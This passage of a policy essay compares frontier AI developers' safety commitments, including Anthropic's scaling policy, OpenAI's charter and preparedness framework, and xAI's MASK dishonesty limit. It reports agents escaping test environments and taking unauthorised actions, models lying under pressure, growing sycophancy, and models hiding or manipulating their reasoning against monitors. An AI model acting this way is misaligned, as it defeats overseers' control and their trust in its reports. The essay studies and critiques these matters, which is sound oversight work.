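| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
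| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

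Suppose Anthropic and a competitor are both about to automate AI research, and one of them cannot show that its models are safe. If Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures, the appendix doesn't require it to delay. This is probably the most likely situation, since Dario Amodei has written that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the two cases where Anthropic does promise to delay, stopping would hurt its competitive position relatively little, because either nobody is close behind or every close competitor has accepted similar burdens.

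Karnofsky describes these commitments as a signal of intentions, with fairly small benefits and downsides, and points out that Anthropic can hardly know what its competitors' safeguards are like. He still thinks the commitments could discourage a race to the bottom if every company tried to show publicly how safe its models were.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence saying that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The 2023 LessWrong post had called for a commitment in the same words, but accompanied by specific observations.

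The five-part test gives different results for the original policy and the current one.

| Part | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Results of capability tests, and whether safeguards are ready | For misalignment, the quality of an argument that models will not commit sabotage |
| Threshold | Defined for ASL-3, largely undefined above it | Numerical for automated AI research, absent for misalignment |
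| Judge | Anthropic | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust in some cases; outside reviewers comment but do not decide |
| Date | Evaluations every three months | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Consequence | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in two of the scenarios in Appendix A |

The current policy requires more explanation than the original, but the consequence is much weaker. Neither version has an independent judge, and ignorance about alignment is a poor excuse for that. Karnofsky is candid about why compulsory outside review comes so late. He says an unreasonable reviewer could damage Anthropic in public, and the company would have little recourse because it had chosen the reviewer and could not reveal the private details. He adds that few suitable organisations existed and that the team spent its limited time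 on other things, though he thinks the requirement should ideally start somewhat earlier. Inexperience was also part of the reason.

### Numbers for research, arguments for alignment

Two rows of the policy's table are useful to compare because the same company wrote both. The row for automated AI research sets a numerical threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers complained that this could mean doubling either the progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress.

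By July there were two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", where AI capabilities advance at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

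The policy gives an example of the rate of progress doubling. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold improvement. Two years at that rate would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when developers achieve that in one year.

The row on misaligned AI applies once AI systems have enough access, independence and ability to deceive that they could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later global catastrophe much more likely. A developer should then make a "strong argument" that the systems will not do this. The argument could draw on restricted access, monitoring, tests showing that a model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic gives no number for any of these, and no example of an argument that would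 be too weak.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how the company makes this argument in practice. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four supporting claims draw on the record of earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the new models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each claim alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could support the stronger conclusion if they would fail for different reasons, but a model that was good at hiding its aims might defeat several of them at once. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

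Ignorance plausibly explains most of the difference between the rows. Researchers can at least try to measure how fast AI is improving, but they have no accepted unit of misalignment, and a capable model might distort the measurement. Ignorance doesn't explain all of the difference, because Anthropic published an imperfect number for the research threshold and kept correcting it, even though it admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It could have done the same for alignment by reporting how often its auditors find flaws that colleagues have planted, since it already plans to test its auditing methods in a similar way.

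Anthropic made its thresholds for automated research and novel biological weapons more detailed after February 2026, once crossing them no longer meant a pause. The biological threshold, for example, used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now depends on whether a model could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. This fits the incentive explanation, in which developers are more willing to be precise when less depends on it. But the same revision also removed the pause for misalignment, and Anthropic renamed that row without changing its requirement. If fear of a forced pause had been the only reason Anthropic gave no number for misalignment, it might have given one by now.

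Companies could still have a commercial incentive to set capability thresholds rather than alignment thresholds. Crossing the research threshold signals that a company's models are extraordinarily capable, which may please investors even as it alarms others, while failing an alignment threshold signals that its product can't be trusted. The policy alone can't show how much this incentive mattered.

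### Karnofsky's case for flexibility

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. Writing for himself rather than for Anthropic, he says that a large voluntary pause was never a main goal of RSPs. They were supposed to make companies build safeguards urgently, try out practices that regulators could later require, and create agreement about the risks. He thinks RSPs partly succeeded. Protecting Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, tricks that get around their safeguards, needed help from many busy departments, and he doubts the company would have managed it without a publicly declared goal. He thinks potential embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews were enough to motivate people without the threat of a halt.

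Karnofsky's main argument against a promise to pause is that a company can end up in what he calls the grey zone, where it can no longer make a good case that risk is low but cannot convincingly show that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer argue well enough that its models would not help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after much work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic described a similar problem in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests, and the slower studies took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. METR's escape clause had relied on a company being able to tell the authorities about an immediate danger. Karnofsky now thinks that was a mistake, because there may be no single threshold that a company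 would reach early enough to prevent harm and late enough to convince other people.

This reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's 2023 essay, under which a developer should stop in the grey zone. Karnofsky answers that policymakers were much less willing to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe than he and METR had expected. He wants to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain". The ASL-3 safeguards were manageable, and Anthropic adopted them without waiting for proof of danger. At the higher levels, the same uncertainty might have required a pause of several years, and Anthropic changed the rule.

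Karnofsky also argues that thresholds distort risk assessment when crossing them would do the developer serious harm. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have been extremely damaging, with little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expected its reports to be more honest without that pressure. His account is unusually direct evidence from inside a company that the consequences of meeting a condition can affect how staff judge whether it has been met.

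Karnofsky also worries about goodharting, satisfying the letter of a target while losing sight of its purpose. He expects this when the people who have to build a safeguard think it is unreasonable. A target can also draw effort away from other work. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. The ASL-4 requirements were so daunting that staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the deadline stayed far away. He concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

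Finally, he thinks a company that paused alone in the grey zone, without persuasive evidence of danger, might look "deluded and over-alarmist". Its competitors would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to offer a draw. A company that had already fallen behind would have less influence over a regulated slowdown. He believes some of its competitors would treat its pause purely as an opportunity.

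Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances. He has a private document about what they might be, and says he may publish a version of it. This resembles the pattern one would expect from the incentives, in which a company's people are more specific in private than in public. However, he says he has very little confidence that he could turn those circumstances into robust conditions, because they depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing. The document may therefore be no more precise than the policy.

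### Broken promise or overdue correction?

Critics objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise it, and had always warned in the text that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had firmly promised to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The company's own wording supports the critics. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who relied on that sentence when choosing to work at Anthropic, or deciding not to campaign against it, had a fair complaint even if the new policy was better.

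One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more saddened by Karnofsky's attitude to regulation, which seemed to the commenter to shirk responsibility. Karnofsky says he is disappointed by the lack of interest in strong regulation but regards it as old news. The objection matters because the case for dropping the pause depends partly on political conditions that a leading AI company can influence.

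GovAI's verdict was mixed, though it credits frameworks like the RSP with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. This supports Karnofsky's view that a policy can be useful without being unbreakable. But Karnofsky also acknowledges that no regulation has come close to requiring a pause in particular circumstances, so no law replaced the part of the RSP that Anthropic gave up.

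His argument about pressure could also be answered without giving up the pause. If executives cannot judge a threshold fairly because crossing it would hurt the company too much, the company could give that decision to an outside judge, as Amador and colleagues' model suggests. An honest outsider might be just as unsure in the grey zone, and the change wouldn't stop careless rivals from taking the lead, but it would at least separate doubts about the evidence from the company's interest in the answer.

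Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, sees the difficulty as one of trust. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), he praised the company's willingness to take bold stands that require substantial sacrifice, but called some of its other choices deeply disappointing. A flexible policy is only about as good as the judgement of the people who apply it. Version 3.0 may be an improvement for someone who trusts Anthropic to act well most of the time, but someone who sees a mixed record can no longer check the company's conduct against a fixed promise.

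### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic slowed down several times in the months after it dropped the pledge. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then suspended some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company later held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and delayed the full internal use of another.

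On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision and that six weeks was "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

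These delays are evidence for Karnofsky's side. A company without a binding rule stopped some of its work, and in November it did so before anything had gone wrong. The rise in the share price also suggests that a short pause costs less than the worked model assumed for an open-ended one. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the delay to reassure regulators. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP, and strictly speaking he was right, since no written threshold triggered the delay. Amodei said the delay could last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. This sets a review date and a consequence, but the company will decide for itself what counts as satisfactory.

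The same announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came closer to a pessimism condition than anything in the current RSP. Amodei wrote that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed it was possible to build AI safely. He then added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike Appendix A, this promise applies whatever competitors do. But its only trigger is a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons not to change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position", because Anthropic could not justify its strategy unless good practice and moderate caution were enough to make the risks acceptable.

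## OpenAI's deadline, its charter and its exception for rivals

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has tied its promises to a competitor's progress, a date and the results of tests, all of which are easier to observe than its leaders' beliefs. It made the first of these promises in 2018, when it was a nonprofit lab with little to lose, and last rewrote the most detailed one in 2025, when it had hundreds of millions of users.

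### Stopping to help a competitor

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the company's changing statements about AGI. In it, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

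That trigger specifies a probability and a time period, so it is more exact than much of what AI companies have published since. But the probability is a forecast, and OpenAI didn't name anyone to make it. Somebody would also have to decide whether the other project was careful enough and really ahead. The mention of agreements suggests that the two sides would negotiate, and a company that didn't want to stop could prolong the talks.

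The clause falls short of a pessimism condition, because it would require nothing of OpenAI if alignment looked hopeless but no careful rival was close. It does take away one common excuse for carrying on, that somebody else would build AGI anyway. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

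OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It kept the Charter clause. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use" to carry out its mission. A duty to publish a principle is weaker than a duty to act on it, and the memorandum does not explain how to apply the clause.

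OpenAI was more careful about how AGI would be verified when a business partner's money depended on it. Willison recounts that for years Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025, the same month as the restructuring, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had achieved it. The arrangement appears to have ended in April 2026. For about six months, then, OpenAI's deal with Microsoft provided for a judge of AGI, while its Charter still did not. OpenAI can't have left this out of the Charter because it didn't know how to appoint a judge.

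In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI, the company Altman runs. The promise to stop and assist was not among them, but Altman did not withdraw it either. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. The campaign did not argue that the conditions for acting on the promise had been met.

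Someone could argue that the charter's clause on assisting a rival now applies, and Anthropic would be the obvious candidate. OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI systems to drive an increasing share of their own development within a few years, so the clause's two-year horizon is no longer remote. But the rival has to get close before OpenAI does, and when the leaders are only months apart, OpenAI can answer that it is just as close. It could also dispute that Anthropic is safety-conscious enough, since Anthropic's models have broken into outside systems too. The two companies came closest to merging in November 2023, when the OpenAI board that had just dismissed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic. The board was trying to resolve a crisis over who should lead the company, so the episode is little evidence of how OpenAI would apply the clause.

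### Four years and a fifth of the computers

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people within four years, or by July 2027. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use a great deal of computing power to run it on alignment research.

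In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI came close to stating a condition. It said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety communities that it had done so. If it was not highly confident in its solutions, it hoped its findings would help everyone plan accordingly. OpenAI had thus set a date, given a rough idea of who would judge success and considered the possibility of failure. But it named no observable result or threshold that would indicate failure, and it left open what planning accordingly would involve.

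The team soon produced a measure it could have used as an observable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises, as people will be with very advanced AI. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's partly mistaken answers and measured how much it improved on the weaker model, as a share of the improvement it would have made if trained on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% after training on correct answers, a score of 75% means the strong model has recovered half of the gap.

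With an extra training technique, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Results were poorer for reward models, which predict what answers people will prefer. OpenAI's researchers concluded that training on human feedback might work badly for superhuman models without further research. OpenAI could have attached a number to its deadline, such as how much of the performance gap between weak supervisors and strong models its methods had to recover by 2027. The number would have been flawed, since a weak model makes different mistakes from a person, but it would have helped outsiders judge whether the four-year plan was on course.

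The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised computing power and had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

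OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed while the company was growing very fast, so the pledge was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year (an invented rate), a fifth of the 2023 level would be under 7% of the total after one year, about 2% after two and less than 1% after three. If the company meant to spread that amount over the four years, the share would be smaller still. Keeping the promise would have been hardest in the first year, when the team was asking for the computing power.

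OpenAI lost two well-known scientists and got some very bad publicity because it broke its commitment. Investors still put in $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, so R was low in the worked model's terms.

The 2027 deadline has not passed, but OpenAI has stopped organising its work around it. In October 2025 Altman announced new targets of an AI system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. The Superalignment plan had also relied on an automated researcher, but only as a means of solving alignment, for which the new targets set no date.

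OpenAI has come closest to judging how hard alignment is in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He thought a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise was unlikely soon, at least without more powerful AI to help develop it. He also reported that chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main way of checking for misalignment, was becoming less effective. It involves reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting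 better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any.

Pachocki did not mention the 2023 deadline, so OpenAI has never explained whether it moved on because alignment was harder than expected or because it had other uses for the computers. A deadline tests how hard a problem is only if people make the planned effort. OpenAI's plan called for a fifth of its 2023 computing power. If Fortune's sources are right, the team never got it, so the deadline did not test how hard alignment is.

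### Thresholds and the rival clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, sets thresholds in three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Some thresholds are quite exact. For example, a model is Critical for self-improvement if, for several months, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

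OpenAI put five other risks into "Research Categories", which have no thresholds. One is nuclear and radiological weapons. The others are working independently over long periods, deliberately doing badly on tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and copying itself without human help. Most people who worry about misaligned AI worry about some combination of those four. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to be measurable, among other things, so OpenAI's stated position is close to the charitable explanation. But the first version of OpenAI's framework, published at the end of 2023, tracked "model autonomy" and set a Critical threshold that included a model that could escape or survive on its own.

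The framework treats misalignment mainly as a risk for safeguards to handle. OpenAI can argue, for instance, that a model is too weak to do severe harm alone, that it reliably follows instructions or human values in unfamiliar situations, or that monitoring would catch misbehavior. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique that appeared soon after the revision, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the old version had covered in a single sentence. But it objected that OpenAI had not specified how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also pointed out that crossing a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment only in the cybersecurity category.

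The revision also added an exception: if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) summarised this as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival already had, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium".

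These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, which could apply when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold. The reasoning behind the exception is the same as Anthropic's. It is sound for misuse but works less well for misalignment, because a rival's uncontrolled model does not make OpenAI's any safer, and two are probably worse than one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out using the exception for misalignment, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met. Staying "more protective" than a rival is also easy if the rival does very little.

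The table applies the five-part test to all three promises.

| Part | Charter clause, 2018 | Superalignment, 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | A careful rival's chance of building AGI | None | Dangerous abilities; for misalignment, an argument that safeguards work |
| Threshold | Better than even within two years, as an example | None beyond very high confidence | Defined for abilities, absent for misalignment |
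| Judge | Unnamed | Loosely, the research community | An internal advisory group and company leaders, with a board committee that can halt releases |
| Date | No review date | July 2027 | A review at least once a year |
| Consequence | Stop competing and assist the rival | Plan accordingly | Withhold release or halt development until safeguards are adequate, unless the rival clause applies |

OpenAI does better than Anthropic on who decides whether to stop. The California agreement confirms that a Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when the framework would allow it. When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the for-profit company's board. He testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally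 asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that every other director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board, and that there was no public evidence of staff dedicated to the committee's oversight. Two delays are still a better record than most AI oversight bodies can show. But OpenAI has not publicly specified any finding about alignment that would oblige the committee to act.

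### What happened at Critical

The framework's first real test came in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued over the incident. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model at that level.

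According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI left the Critical safeguards unspecified because it intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. By September it had not updated the framework, which was 17 months old, although it had promised to review it every year. The campaign complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them. Some critics also accuse the company of breaching the framework with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

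OpenAI was stricter in practice than its missing rules might suggest. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that it was holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". This is close to applying a pessimism condition, since a lack of evidence about alignment was stopping a frontier company from training a model. But OpenAI did not disclose how much evidence it needed. It restarted the run on 28 August, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did so because the evidence had become strong or because the delay had become expensive.

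The same announcement contains a much more precise rule for a smaller problem. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies an observable trigger, who judges it, a time limit and a consequence, and it requires proof of safety rather than proof of danger. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors, so the company is willing to pay for precision. Both explanations for vagueness predict that this rule would be more precise, because pausing one job for an afternoon is much less disruptive than pausing a generation of models, and security boundaries are easier to define than good intentions.

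OpenAI's two frameworks give a better comparison. In May 2026 it published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. Breaking the new framework can lead to penalties in California. Not For Private Gain found that it omits several commitments in the Preparedness Framework, including the one to stop development when a model reaches Critical, and that it applies mostly to models released outside the company. The incentive explanation predicts both the omissions and the limited scope.

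OpenAI may have a more innocent reason for leaving the promise to halt out of the legal document. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires, and a company has no duty to give regulators more than they ask for. Even if the omission is reasonable, it is still a decision about legal exposure, not a result of ignorance. However, the legal document lists loss of control as a risk, seemingly because of regulators, while the voluntary framework has no such tracked category.

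The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### OpenAI's reasons for keeping its options open

Altman's April principles include "adaptability", the view that because the future is very unpredictable, a company has to be ready to change its positions as it learns. His example is GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. He now calls that worry misplaced, though he credits it with leading the company to release models gradually and learn from each one. GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, but heeding it only delayed a model with little commercial value by some months, so it doesn't show that obeying such alarms is a mistake. The argument against obeying them gets stronger as delays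 get more expensive, but so does the company's incentive to judge an alarm false.

Pachocki gives a more serious reason. The best argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to secure infrastructure and defend against hostile AI systems. A rule that stopped OpenAI could leave everyone else exposed. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, and says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary. It apparently did so again in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. No published threshold required the pause, and none required Anthropic's delays.

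Since then OpenAI has moved towards more formal requirements, but has adopted few so far. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

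On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. They proposed limits on capability that all labs would share. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which would at least tie a limit to the ability Pachocki says is getting worse. They did not say where the limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

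OpenAI's leaders have also criticised the idea behind their own exception, which lets the company make its safety depend on what its rivals do. Altman said at a conference held by the software company Salesforce that no company should do that, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

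## xAI and Google DeepMind: published thresholds for untrustworthy models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published numerical thresholds for what their models can do, but neither has published one for misalignment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closer in August 2025, when it published a limit on how often a model could lie in a public test and still be fit for release. Google DeepMind has set levels for how well a model can reason about deceiving the people who oversee it. These cases give some idea of what the public gains when a company publishes a threshold.

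### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

xAI's limit used a test called MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complained that many supposed tests of honesty only checked whether a model's answers were true. A model that knows more will do better on such a test even if it lies just as often.

In MASK, testers first put the model in a situation where lying would benefit it and record its answer. They then ask about the same fact in a separate, neutral conversation to find out what the model believes. Finally, they compare the two answers.

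Suppose a travel company tells a model to defend a brochure that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, and the model assures a customer that the brochure is right. If the model answers "Canberra" whenever it is asked neutrally what the capital is, it has lied to the customer. If it answers "Sydney", it is honest but mistaken, and loses marks only for accuracy. If its neutral answers keep changing, it has no settled belief to contradict, so the testers cannot count its assurance as a lie.

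*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of pressure that the scenarios apply. In some, the model must discuss well-documented facts in a situation that encourages lying, or decide whether to stand by a falsehood it told earlier. In others, someone asks it to make up statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. A model that complies with these requests is often just following instructions.

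Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In a forum post, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, they reported that the models lied between 20% and 60% of the time under pressure, and that telling a model to always be honest improved its honesty by about 12%.

xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. This can flatter a model whose beliefs are unsettled. If a model has consistent beliefs on 800 questions out of 1,000 and lies on 430 of them, its rate is 43%, although it lied in 54% of the cases where it could have.

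### A limit of one in two

In February 2025 xAI published its *RMF Draft* (2025), an early risk management framework that covered only models the company had not yet begun to develop. xAI planned to update the framework within three months but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report, as Nolan pointed out that July in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

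On 20 August, xAI published the finished framework, which required a model to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" to be acceptable for deployment (xAI, 2025). The *Grok 4 Model Card* (xAI, 2025), a safety report published the same day, gave Grok 4's rate as 43%.

xAI almost certainly knew that its best model would pass. A limit of 40% would have ruled out a product that had already been on sale for a month. xAI gave no reason for choosing one half, and since it is also the number anybody might pick without thinking, nobody can show that the company fitted the limit to the score. But it was lenient by any standard, since it fell near the top of the range that Ren and colleagues had found across models.

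xAI also tested Grok 4 with an instruction to be honest in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. xAI found that adding this instruction sharply reduced deception. It is fair to test a product in the form customers will use, but a model that lies less because it was told to may not be honest when it has a reason to ignore the instruction.

The table lists the rates in order of release. They come from xAI's own reports, except for Grok 4 Fast's score, which comes from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a Microsoft page for cloud customers.

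| Model | Version of the test | Dishonesty rate | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% | Under 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | MASK | 47% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | MASK | 49% when it reasons first, 46% when it doesn't | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | MASK, modified by xAI | 27% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

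Six days after xAI published the limit, the second model in the table exceeded it. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI suggested that the high rate was partly due to safety training that taught the model to answer any request that showed no clear harmful intent. The company did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant, so it concluded that the results raised no serious concerns and released the model. Earlier in the same report, it had acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat.

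The framework gave xAI plenty of room to do this. A criterion for deployment implies that a model which fails it should not be released, but xAI never wrote down what it would do if a model failed, such as retraining it or telling a regulator. xAI also reserved the right to decide that, for some kinds of release, the expected benefits outweighed "the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that might still be worth giving to trusted defenders. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI argued that the risk was low and did not use this exception.

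Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point when it reasoned before answering. If we treat MASK's 1,000 questions as a random sample of possible questions, the standard error at that score is about 1.6 points, so a different thousand might easily have put the model over the limit. xAI's framework had no margin for this sampling error. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that honesty training had reduced the model's lying, though it still lied more than Grok 4. Its rate of sycophancy, or giving up a correct answer to agree with the user, had roughly tripled. The framework named sycophancy as a trait that could contribute to losing control of AI, but set no limit on it.

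### Whether MASK measures the right thing

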